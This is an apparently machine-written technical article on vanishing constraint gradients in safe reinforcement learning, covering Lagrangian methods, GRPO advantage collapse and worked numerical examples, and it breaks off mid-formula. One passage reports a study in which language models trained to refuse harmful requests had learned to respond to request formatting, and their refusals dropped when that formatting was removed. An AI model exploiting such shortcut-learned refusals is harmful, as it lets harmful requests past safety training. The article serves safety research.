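# Vanishing constraint gradients in safe reinforcement learning

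## Constrained reinforcement learning and the gradient of a safety constraint

A vanishing constraint gradient is a problem in safe reinforcement learning, where engineers train a machine by trial and error to avoid accidents. The machine learns what to avoid from the accidents in its training data. As it gets better at avoiding them, the data contain fewer accidents, and the constraint gradient, the part of the training signal that concerns safety, shrinks towards zero. This can happen while the machine still operates quite close to an accident.

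In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot controller, a driving program, or a language model) acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for how well it does. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that outputs action probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a drive across town or an answer to a question, and its return is the total reward over that run. Training consists of running many episodes and adjusting θ to increase the average return.

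In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, to record danger. The simplest cost is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. A violation is any event the designer counts as a failure, such as a collision or a harmful answer.

### The constrained problem

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, motivated the set-up with an industrial robot arm that is learning to assemble a product and could damage itself, the plant or the people near it along the way. They used a formulation that goes back to Altman's work of 1999, the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The problem is to

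maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ d

where J_r(θ) is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ, J_c(θ) is its expected total cost per episode, and d is the threshold, the largest expected cost the constraint allows. Many papers also discount later steps, so that a collision late in an episode counts for less than one near its start. The argument does not depend on this.

Limiting the expected cost is one of several ways to formulate a safety constraint. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compared seven, including a limit on the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state and a requirement that every step be safe with probability one. They attributed the popularity of expected cost to its similarity to expected reward. Both are averages of sums over an episode, so a method built for one carries over to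 the other. If the cost is binary and an episode can contain at most one violation, J_c equals the violation probability p, the probability that an episode contains a violation. If an episode can contain several violations, J_c is the expected number of violations, which is at least p, so an upper limit on J_c also limits p.

### The policy gradient, for reward and for cost

To improve a policy, the training algorithm needs to know in which direction to move θ. The obvious route would be to differentiate the return, but nobody can differentiate a collision, and the environment is usually a black box. The way round this is to notice that θ affects the average return only by making some episodes more likely and others less likely. Write P_θ(τ) for the probability of an episode τ and R(τ) for its return. The expected return is the sum of P_θ(τ)·R(τ) over all possible episodes, and only the first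 factor depends on θ. By a rule of calculus, the gradient of P_θ(τ) equals P_θ(τ) times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting that in turns the sum back into an average:

∇J_r(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

The second factor inside the average is the episode's score, a term that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes from statistics. It is the direction in which to move θ to make that episode more likely. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. The score is therefore the sum of ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) over the steps of the episode, where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The algorithm can compute this sum without a model of the environment.

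In practice, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each score by its episode's return, and averages the results. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this weights every action in an episode equally, by the return of the whole episode. Later refinements weight each action only by the rewards that follow it, which reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its expected value.

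The score's average over all episodes is zero because probabilities must add up to one, so making some episodes more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its teaching material on policy optimization, proves this and shows that subtracting a constant from every return therefore does not change the expected gradient. The policy gradient thus depends only on differences in return between episodes. If every episode had a return of 7, the gradient would be zero, just as it would be if every return were 0.

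Nothing in the derivation required R to be a reward. Put the episode's total cost C(τ) in its place and the result is the constraint gradient:

∇J_c(θ) = E[ C(τ) · ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

The gradient of a safety constraint points in the direction in which expected cost grows fastest, so training should step the opposite way. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) extends a method for fine-tuning large language and vision-language models to handle constraints. Its reward and cost terms have the same form. For each sampled output in a group, the output's reward or cost minus the group mean is multiplied by the score, and the products are averaged over the group. If the cost is binary and no output in the group violates the constraint, every cost equals the group mean, so the cost term is zero before any further scaling.

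Counting safe episodes instead of violations doesn't solve the problem, even though safe episodes are much more common. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) derives a gradient for the probability that a whole episode stays safe, in which each episode's score is multiplied by 1 if the episode is safe and by 0 otherwise. Because scores average to zero, this gradient is the gradient of the violation probability with its sign reversed. A batch of only safe episodes gives an average of raw scores instead of zeros, but that average is zero plus sampling noise, so the policy moves slightly in a direction unrelated to danger.

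### Putting a price on cost

The two gradients usually pull in different directions, and something has to weigh them against each other. The standard device is the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into a single objective:

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ·(J_c(θ) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a nonnegative penalty subtracted from the return for each violation. If λ is 5, an episode with a return of 8 and one violation counts as 3. The policy gradient of the Lagrangian has the same formula as before, with R(τ) − λ·C(τ) as the outcome. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) writes it this way.

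Their experiments also show why designers prefer to set a limit and let training find the penalty weight λ. They trained six simulated robots to keep average motor torque under 25%. With λ fixed at 0.1, a two-legged walker averaged 13.6%, well below the limit, while a humanoid stayed above it at 28.5%. When the algorithm adjusted λ itself, the six robots ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, mostly close to the limit but not always under it.

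The threshold d does not appear in the policy gradient of the Lagrangian because the product λd does not depend on θ, as *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes in passing. The threshold influences the policy only through λ, which the algorithm raises when measured cost is above d and lowers when it is below. Changing λ only rescales the constraint gradient estimated from the data, so it cannot make a zero estimate nonzero.

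### Budgets and prohibitions

The severity of this problem depends heavily on the limit d. When d is above zero, the constraint permits some violations. In Tessler and colleagues' smallest experiment, a simulated Mars rover crosses a grid to a goal. It sometimes slips in a random direction, and the shorter routes pass more rocks. They trained it once with a permitted crash probability of 0.5 and once with 0.01. The looser the limit, the more risk the rover can take for a shorter trip. When taking more risk increases reward like this, the best policy tends to keep violating the constraint at about the permitted rate, so violations continue to appear in the training data. Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 0.01 on stepping into lava in a small grid world and trained for 512,000 episodes. A policy exactly at that limit throughout would have supplied about 5,000 episodes with a violation to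 learn from.

The cost limit in a safety constraint can be lax. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) observe in *SB-TRPO* that most work uses positive limits, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common suite of simulated test tasks. A policy that incurs 25 units of cost in every episode meets that limit. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of expected-cost constraints in general, and remark that even one collision is unacceptable in driving.

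For failures of that kind, the natural threshold is d = 0, which prohibits them outright. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability. Kanwar and colleagues argue for this formulation partly because existing constrained algorithms can run on it unchanged. But a policy that meets this threshold produces no violations from which to estimate the constraint gradient, whereas a policy allowed a positive cost budget can still produce some. Kanwar and colleagues also report that Lagrangian methods have difficulty recovering once they become over-cautious, especially when the cost is sparse or binary.

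The theory also has a problem when the cost limit d is zero. For its Lagrangian method, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below d. If costs are non-negative and d = 0, no such policy exists, because the average cost cannot be negative.

The two cases are less distinct in practice than in theory. A threshold of one in a million is formally a budget, but a batch of a thousand episodes at that rate has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing any violations. The relevant quantity for learning is the expected number of violations per batch.

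### A running example

A problem small enough to work out by hand shows the difficulty. In each episode, the agent makes a single decision by picking a position μ. Random noise with standard deviation σ is added to μ, and the agent ends up at the resulting position a. The reward is a, so expected reward rises with μ. Ending up above a boundary b is a violation with a cost of 1. For example, the agent could be a vehicle that earns more the closer it stops to a ledge. The agent knows μ and σ but not b, and it learns only whether it crossed the boundary.

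One-step problems with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise are a familiar test bench. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) uses one to check gradient estimates against exact answers, and *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) uses one to show what the noise does. Without noise, the cost as a function of μ would be a step: flat at 0 below b, flat at 1 above it, with no slope for a gradient to follow. Noise blurs the step into a smooth S-shaped curve, and this curve is the violation probability p. It depends only on the safety distance

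z = (b − μ)/σ

which is the gap between the chosen position and the boundary, in units of the noise. At z = 2 the violation probability is 2.3%. The curve is steepest at the boundary and flattens out on either side.

*Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) gives a formula for the score of a Gaussian policy with fixed noise, which reduces here to (a − μ)/σ². Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the edge is at b = 2. An episode that ends at 2.4 has a score of 2.4 and a cost of 1, so it adds 2.4 to the sum that estimates the constraint gradient, and the safety term pushes μ down. An episode that ends at 1.9 has a score of 1.9 but a cost of 0, so it adds nothing. The binary cost is the same for this episode, which ended 0.1 short of the edge, as for one that ended at −3.

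With a budget of d = 0.01, the best policy has z = 2.33, and 1% of episodes go over the edge. No policy in this example can satisfy a strict prohibition, because Gaussian noise has some chance of reaching any distance. The closest approximation is to make z so large that violations never occur in practice. At z = 6, the probability of a violation is about one in a billion.

Suppose the agent is at μ = 0 with σ = 1 and runs a thousand episodes. The chance that all thousand costs are zero is 99.97% if b is 5, and they are almost certainly all zero if b is 50. When they are all zero in both cases, the same random draws produce identical positions, rewards and costs, so an algorithm that uses only these records must make the same update. The expected reward gradient is 1 in both cases, so μ increases. Once μ reaches 3, the agent goes over the edge about once in 44 episodes if b is 5, while μ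 is still 47 units from the edge if b is 50.

The thousand zeros all but rule out a boundary at 2, since a clean run that long would then have had about a one in ten billion chance. But they do not distinguish a boundary at 5 from one at 50, and the constraint gradient computed from them is zero in both cases. The remaining questions are which part of the safety signal has been lost and what can replace it, other than having the agent cross the boundary again.

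## Why the gradient shrinks as violations become rare

With the edge at 5 and the agent at 0, the thousand zeros in the running example give an estimated constraint gradient of exactly zero. The true gradient has shrunk to about 0.0000015, and the estimate misses it. These two problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

### The true gradient

When the cost is binary, safe episodes contribute nothing to the average that defines the constraint gradient. Violations make up a share p of all episodes, so the average over everything is p times the average over the episodes that contain a violation:

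∇p = E[ C · score ] = p · E[ score | violation ]

The first factor shrinks as the agent gets safer, but the second can grow. The second factor is the average score of a violating episode. When violations are hard to reach, an episode needs unusual actions to reach one, and unusual actions tend to have large scores. Dividing both sides by p shows that the second factor equals ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. It measures the proportional change in the violation probability as the parameters move, while ∇p measures the absolute change.

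There is a ceiling on how far growth in the second factor can make up for the shrinking of the first. Scores average to zero, so E[C · score] is the covariance of cost and score, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a covariance to the product of the two standard deviations. A binary cost has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). For any direction in which one might move the parameters, then,

|slope of p in that direction| ≤ √(p(1−p)) × (standard deviation of the score in that direction)

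If the violation probability p falls from 1% to 0.01%, its square root falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A hundredfold drop in p therefore lowers the upper bound on the gradient's size tenfold, provided the spread of the score stays the same.

The gradient usually lies far below this ceiling, which it reaches only if the score takes one value in every violating episode and another in every safe one. In the running example with σ = 1, the score is the distance between where the agent aimed and where it ended up, which varies widely among safe episodes too. At z = 5 the ceiling is 0.00054, and the gradient is 360 times smaller.

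The proviso about the spread of the score matters because p can shrink without the gradient shrinking in proportion. An agent with noise σ = 0.002 that aims 0.008 short of the edge has z = 4, so its p is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 700 times lower than that of an agent with σ = 1 at z = 2. Yet its gradient is larger, at 0.067 compared with 0.054. With so little noise, a tiny change of aim can take the agent from almost never crossing the edge to almost always crossing it, so p changes steeply in between. A policy that becomes safer by becoming more precise can therefore keep a large constraint gradient.

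### What a batch of episodes shows

An algorithm has to estimate the true gradient from n episodes. Each episode is free of violations with probability 1 − p, so if the episodes are independent, the whole batch is free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every cost in such a batch is zero, and so is the estimated gradient. Even for the precise agent, whose true gradient is large, the estimate is zero in 97% of thousand-episode batches.

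The table lists values for σ = 1. The last column is the relative error, which is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from 1,000 episodes divided by the true gradient.

| z | p | ∇p | ∇ log p | Chance of no violation in 1,000 episodes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 2.4 | about 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0044 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 | 0.97 | 5.6 |
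| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.2 | 0.9997 | 59 |

At z = 2, a batch contains about 23 violations and the estimate is reasonably good. At z = 3, a batch contains one or two on average, and a quarter of batches contain none. At z = 4, only one batch in 32 contains any violations. The agent needs about 440 episodes to collect ten violations at z = 2, about 316,000 at z = 4 and about 35 million at z = 5.

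The gradient of log p instead grows, from 2.4 to 5.2, so the same small parameter change reduces the violation probability by a larger proportion as the agent gets safer. At z = 4, the agents that cross the edge have an average score of 4.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a single crossing would be enough to estimate the gradient of log p to within about 5%. This precision depends on having only one parameter, since the score of a single violation is mostly noise in a network with millions of them. Ordinary sampling hardly ever finds a crossing, so importance sampling draws episodes from a distribution in which violations are common.

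Subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the cost, from each episode's cost makes the estimate from an empty batch nonzero but hardly informative. The estimate is then minus the baseline times the average score. With the correct constant baseline, p, the expected contribution of an empty batch at z = 4 is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, while its random variation is about 10⁻⁶. A safety critic, a learned function that predicts future violations, can do better in longer episodes, because its prediction may rise after one action and fall after another even when no violation follows. However, the information it adds comes from violations in earlier batches and is limited to what the critic has retained from them.

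Weighting the safe episodes instead makes the noise worse. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, first derived the gradient in which only fully safe episodes count. Their simulated agent had to cross a map with five obstacles, and training took up to two million episodes, depending on the weight given to safety. They attributed part of the slowness to the estimate being zero for every unsafe episode, which is a problem early in training, when the agent often hits obstacles. Late in training, the noise of the raw scores becomes the main problem. In the running example at z = 4, the relative error is 236, compared with 5.6 for the version that weights violations. In a 2023 follow-up, Chen and colleagues added a learned critic to this gradient and proved that it lowers the variance.

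### Why a larger step does not help

In the Lagrangian, the multiplier λ can compensate for a small constraint gradient by scaling it up. Suppose the designer wants to hold the agent of the running example at z = 4, where the reward gradient of 1 pushes it towards the edge and the constraint gradient is only 0.00013. The two balance when λ times 0.00013 equals 1, which makes λ about 7,500.

In 31 batches out of 32 there is no violation, and the reward pushes the agent towards the edge unopposed, with a strength of 1. The remaining batch typically has one crossing, with a score of about 4.2. Averaged over a thousand episodes and multiplied by 7,500, that score pushes the agent back with a strength of about 32. Over a long enough run, the pushes cancel, as the theory requires. This works if the steps are so small that the policy barely moves over those 32 batches, but then the algorithm is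 in effect using a batch of 32,000 episodes. The multiplier doesn't make violations any easier to find. It also doesn't reduce the relative error, because it scales the noise as much as the signal.

The same arithmetic applies to a higher learning rate, and to optimisers that rescale the gradient automatically.

### The result for language models

For language models, the result goes back to Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They studied the stage at which developers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it further to earn reward for its answers. Their theorem concerns a single input x, such as one question, and the gradient of the expected reward V(x; θ) for it:

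‖∇V(x; θ)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

L is the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. The standard deviation is over the answers the model might give to x. The factor γ measures how strongly the model's parameters can influence its raw output for the next token (formally, the largest norm of that output's Jacobian over all positions and possible beginnings of an answer). The theorem assumes that the reward is bounded, between −1 and 1 in the paper's version, and that the model turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the usual softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to one.

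The power 2/3 is not essential. Under the same assumptions, the score of one token has length at most √2 · γ, and Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the gradient's length by √(2L) · γ times the standard deviation itself, which is tighter. The theorem shows that when nearly all answers to a question earn the same reward, the gradient for that question is close to zero, whether the reward is excellent or terrible. Razin and colleagues proved a similar bound for proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

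They then checked how often this happens in two small language models on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the seven, many inputs had almost no spread in reward although their average reward was low. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards for these inputs less than for others. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between an input's initial spread and how much its reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers.

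A correlation like this could also arise because the model never sampled a good answer, which would be the second loss rather than the first. To separate the two, Razin and colleagues replaced text generation with classification tasks that had only a few labels, so that they could compute the exact gradient from the reward of every label. They first trained the networks to treat several labels per example as correct. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was one the network had learned to avoid. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training got there quickly. A small true gradient is therefore enough to stall learning, even with perfect sampling. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as one over the variance of the reward,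 which is proportional to 1/p for a binary score and a small p.

Their attempts to rescale the gradient failed, as expected from the arithmetic. All the main runs used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient. But Adam adjusts the gradient of the whole batch, so inputs with no spread in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. On NarrativeQA, the default learning rate gave an average training reward of 0.101, while rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. A round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537, and a shortened round on 1% of the inputs achieved 96% of what the full round did.

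These experiments used small models and covered cases where nearly all answers are poor. When Razin and colleagues measured how common the problem was, they excluded inputs with an average reward above 0.9, reasoning that a vanishing gradient does no harm where the reward is already high. That is reasonable for ordinary rewards, but it may not hold for a safety constraint, which a model can violate even when its average reward is very high. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts has an average safety score of 0.9999, which leaves almost no room to improve the reward. If the threshold is one in a million, the model's rate of harmful answers is still 100 times the limit.

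### Groups of answers with equal scores

The most literal form of the vanishing gradient occurs in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that Girgis and colleagues extended to constraints. For a group of G answers to the same prompt, GRPO not only subtracts the group mean but also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, which multiplies the answer's score, is called its advantage:

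advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a group has eight answers, and each safe answer earns 1 and each violation 0. If all eight are safe, every advantage is zero. If one is a violation, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the violation gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven safe answers gets +0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation triples the weight of the lone violation, and would increase it more in a larger group, but it has no effect when the group contains no violations.

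A group produces a signal only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains both safe and violating answers. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a mixed group as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that an answer is a violation and G is the group size. With groups of eight, 99% are mixed at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1, 8% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but at p = 0.001 it takes about 700 answers to one prompt to have an even chance of a mixed group.

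The best data on how often such groups occur in real training come from mathematics. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of a run on a standard set of competition problems, with groups of eight. The rewards had no variance in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 58.77%, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. This was not a safety run, and the count does not separate groups that were all right from groups that were all wrong, so the rise could come from either. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, between 28% and 45%, for models of five sizes, also in mathematics. It notes that the usual monitoring does not reveal the problem, because loss and accuracy curves look stable even though the updates no longer have any effect.

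Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the opposite case in safety training, where violations are common. They trained language models on harmful requests with a binary safety reward, and half of their groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe, which gave those groups zero advantages. The models still changed, because GRPO objectives often contain other terms, including one that rewards variety, and these kept acting when the safety term was zero. The unsafe answers stayed frequent and became more varied. Three existing methods for repairing collapsed advantages did no better than plain GRPO, with average error rates (harmful answers and needless refusals together) between 16.1% and 16.5%, against 15.5%. Giving the model safe answers to imitate helped, raising the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 24% to 50% in one comparison. When every group contains only safe answers, Chen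 and colleagues regard the missing signal as a sign that training has finished.

A second study, *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt that. It followed the safety training of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After about 100 training steps, the reward levelled off near its maximum of 1.0, and the part of the loss that drives the policy gradient fell sharply. The study tracked this loss rather than the share of groups without variance, but a lower limit on that share is easy to calculate. If 99% of answers are safe, at least 92% of groups of eight contain no violation, and more if the failures are concentrated on a few prompts.

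At that point, the models' safety still depended partly on how requests were formatted. Liu and colleagues removed the formatting that normally surrounds a user's request, leaving the request itself unchanged. One model trained with GRPO had resisted 98.65% of the harmful requests taken from a collection of real conversations, but it resisted 72.16% once the formatting was removed. They conclude that the models had partly learned to refuse in response to the format, and that training could not correct this once the gradient had vanished. Their evidence for the gradient's role is indirect. Their own method kept the gradient from vanishing and substantially reduced the loss of resistance, but it also changed the training data and added a term that penalised reliance on the format, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

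He and colleagues propose getting non-zero advantages from a uniform group by including invented rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation. This improved accuracy on mathematics problems by 4 to 6 percentage points. In a group of eight safe answers, one invented reward of 0.5 would give each real answer an advantage of +0.35. But since all eight get the same advantage, the update is proportional to the plain average of their scores, which, as with the safe-episode weighting above, is almost entirely noise with respect to danger.

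### The contrast with sparse reward

Reinforcement learning has long had a similar problem, in which success is so rare that the agent has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem for GRPO. If p is now the probability of a correct answer, a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)^G, and such a group gives no preference between its answers. The same formula gives the probability of a group without violations when p is the probability of a violation. The half of the groups in Chen and Zhang's experiment that were all unsafe are another example of rare success, because the rare event there was a safe answer.

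When an agent learns from a rare violation, it becomes less likely to commit another, so its next batch contains fewer violations to learn from. Rare rewards have the opposite effect, because an agent that finds one becomes more likely to find it again.

A policy with two actions shows the size of this effect. If one action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). When that action earns a reward and the agent follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1, p rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 in about 9,000 updates, then to 0.01 in about 900 more and to 0.1 in about 95 more. When the action is a violation that the agent is trying to avoid, p falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in about 95 updates, then to 0.001 in about 900 more and to 0.0001 in about 9,000 more. Each tenfold reduction in violations therefore takes about ten times as long as the previous one, whereas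 each tenfold increase in reward takes about a tenth as long. Sampling widens this gap, because as violations become rarer, each update needs more episodes to include one.

Reward learners eventually face the same problem. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, trained two models on mathematics problems that the larger one already solved 82.5% of the time at the first attempt, and describe how the learning signal disappears when every answer in a group is right. They restored the signal by having the model produce half of the answers in each group by choosing evenly among the likely next tokens instead of favouring the likeliest, so that some answers were wrong again. The larger model's accuracy on a harder competition rose to 41.7%, compared with 26.6% with ordinary GRPO. Wrong answers in mathematics training use up only computing time, and a trainer who runs out of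 wrong answers can also switch to harder problems, whereas a vehicle near a ledge would have to drive over the edge to produce new failures.

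## Why a satisfied constraint hides its threshold

The threshold d is a constant, so it drops out of the derivative, and even a perfectly estimated constraint gradient contains no information about where the limit is. At z = 3 in the running example, the gradient is the same whether the designer allows violations in 0.14% of episodes or in half of them. The threshold affects training only through the optimiser, the part of the algorithm that compares measured cost with d and sets the weight of the constraint gradient. Most optimisers give the gradient little or no weight while the constraint is slack, meaning that the policy satisfies it with room to spare.

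### The multiplier as a running tally

After each batch of episodes, a Lagrangian method updates its multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(measured cost − d))

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose λ = 1, η = 1 and d = 0.01, and no batch contains a violation. Each update subtracts 0.01, so λ reaches zero after 100 updates. It then stays at zero for as long as the clean run lasts. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the point at which the boundary signal is lost.

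As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the net amount by which measured cost has exceeded d. Once λ has fallen to zero, only excess violations can raise it again. With d = 0.01, the agent in the running example should stop at z = 2.33, where the constraint gradient is 0.0267. To balance the reward gradient of 1 there, λ must be 37.5. If η = 1 and each batch has 1,000 episodes, raising λ from 0 to 37.5 takes 37,500 more violations than the limit allows. Raising η to 100 cuts this to 375, but λ then drops by 1 with every batch that has no violations, so 38 such batches return it to zero.

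If d = 0, the update never subtracts anything, so λ cannot decrease. Kanwar and colleagues argue that this makes Lagrangian methods very sensitive to the starting value of λ, because a small value risks unsafe behaviour and a large one leads to lasting over-caution. Their experiments with d = 0 include examples of both. In a task where a simulated robot must reach a goal among hazards, one Lagrangian method completed only 47% of episodes without a violation. Another completed 79%, but its average return was close to zero when episodes with violations counted as zero.

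By the same tally, enforcing a prohibition this way takes a very large number of violations. At η = 1 and 1,000 episodes per batch, the agent would have to commit 7.5 million of them to build up the multiplier of about 7,500 that holds it at z = 4. Even then, the estimated gradient that λ multiplies would usually be zero.

### Hinges and linearised constraints

Another common approach subtracts a hinge penalty, κ·max(0, J_c − d), from the expected return, where κ is a fixed weight. The penalty is zero up to the threshold d and then rises in proportion to the excess, so its gradient is zero below d and κ·∇J_c above it.

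In the running example with d = 0.01, a hinge penalty with κ = 100 has zero gradient at a violation probability of 0.99%. Just above 1%, its gradient has magnitude 2.7 and outweighs the opposing reward gradient of 1. The agent then oscillates across the limit by an amount that depends on its step size. With κ = 20, the penalty is too weak to stop the agent at the limit, and it settles at a violation probability of 2.1%. The hinge takes effect immediately because it has no running total to rebuild, but only when the violation probability is above the limit.

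Constrained Policy Optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, has no penalty at all. For each update it looks for the change Δ in the parameters that most increases reward while satisfying

J_c(θ) + ∇J_c(θ)·Δ ≤ d

The left-hand side is a straight-line prediction of the cost after the update. A second condition, the trust region, limits how much the action probabilities may change in one update. If no policy within the trust region satisfies the cost limit, the method ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can.

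This condition does contain d, but only as the amount by which the current cost is below d. The method divides that amount by the gradient to get a distance, so a tiny gradient makes the distance far too large. With the edge at 5, the agent at 0 and d = 0.01, the exact gradient is 0.0000015, and the linear approximation predicts that the agent can move about 6,700 units before it reaches the limit. The true distance is 2.7 units. If the batch contains no violations, the estimated gradient is zero and the predicted distance is infinite.

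The trust region then has to provide all the protection. A typical setting lets this agent move 0.14 units per update. That is cautious enough for a limit of 1%, because violations show up in the data well before the agent reaches that limit. It is far too loose for a limit of one in a million. An agent that starts exactly at the one-in-a-million limit and collects batches of 1,000 episodes needs about ten updates to have an even chance of seeing a violation. By then its violation probability is about 400 times the limit.

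### When a zero multiplier is correct

One could object that none of this is a defect. The standard conditions for a constrained optimum include complementary slackness,

λ·(J_c − d) = 0

which means that either the policy is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero. A speed limit of 200 has no effect on someone who wants to drive at 80, and an optimiser that made them drive at 70 because of it would be making a mistake. If the reward in the running example peaked at position 1 and the edge were at 5, the agent would settle at 1, with a violation probability of 0.003%. Any force from a 1% limit would only reduce its reward.

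This is a good argument about the optimum, but it explains little about how the agent gets there. In the running example, the reward keeps rising past 1, up to the constraint boundary and beyond, and the correct multiplier at the optimum is 37.5. A multiplier of zero earlier in training means only that the agent has not yet reached the optimum.

Fan and colleagues prove that this situation is general. If every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost breaks the limit, then every optimal policy for the constrained problem has an expected cost of exactly d. To see why, consider a policy whose expected cost is below d, and mix in a little of a reward-maximising policy so that the agent's visits to each combination of state and action are a weighted average of the two. Expected reward and expected cost are then weighted averages too. The mixture therefore has a higher expected reward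 than the original policy, and it stays within the limit if the share of the reward-maximising policy is small enough, so the original policy was not optimal. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and allows any policy, so it applies to a neural network only if the network can represent an optimal policy.

Whether a zero multiplier does harm depends first on whether maximising reward moves the policy towards the cost limit. If it does, the optimiser has to respond in time, which it can do when steps are small and costs appear promptly in the data. This is workable if the budget allows some overshoot, and many constrained algorithms do end up near their limits. If even one crossing is unacceptable, the response comes too late, because the multiplier grows only after measured cost has exceeded d.

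For a prohibition, complementary slackness does not determine λ, because a policy that never violates has J_c = 0 = d and satisfies the condition for every value of λ. Such a policy also minimizes J_c, so if J_c is smooth, its gradient there is zero, and the penalty gradient λ·∇J_c is zero however large λ is. If the reward gradient is not zero at that policy, no finite multiplier can balance it, even with perfect measurement.

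### Drift, violation and recovery

Training can therefore cycle. While the agent is safe, the multiplier shrinks and the reward pushes the agent towards the limit. After the agent crosses the limit, the multiplier grows and eventually pushes the agent back, sometimes much further than necessary. The multiplier then shrinks again.

The running example shows how long an agent can stay over the limit. The agent starts at 0 with the edge at 5, λ starts at 1, and the limit d is 0.01. The learning rate is 0.01 for the position and 1 for λ, and all costs and gradients are exact. After 100 updates, λ has fallen to zero and the agent is at position 1. After 267 updates, the violation probability reaches the limit, with λ still at zero. It then climbs for about 140 more updates and peaks at 10%, ten times the limit. Some 700 updates after the crossing, it is still 2%.

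A multiplier learning rate of 100 lowers the peak to about 2%. But λ then rises past 37.5 to roughly 50, which pushes the agent back inside the limit, and λ starts to fall again. These swings die out if the algorithm measures costs immediately. If the cost estimate lags by more than about 37 updates, for example because it averages over old episodes, a linear approximation near the limit predicts that the swings will grow.

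Belouadah and colleagues measured how long such episodes last. They trained simulated robots for 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each and counted the epochs from the start of a violation (an average cost above the limit) to the return to safety. For a four-legged robot, recovery took 3.6 epochs on average where the constraint gradient was small and 5.3 where it was large. The figures were 2.3 and 6.2 for a humanoid, and 4.2 and 7.5 for a two-legged runner. The longest average is about 150,000 steps above the limit.

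These recovery times are for their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, which they designed to recover quickly. It keeps the ordinary multiplier but adds a second term, so that the total weight on the constraint gradient is

λ + α·max(0, J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖²

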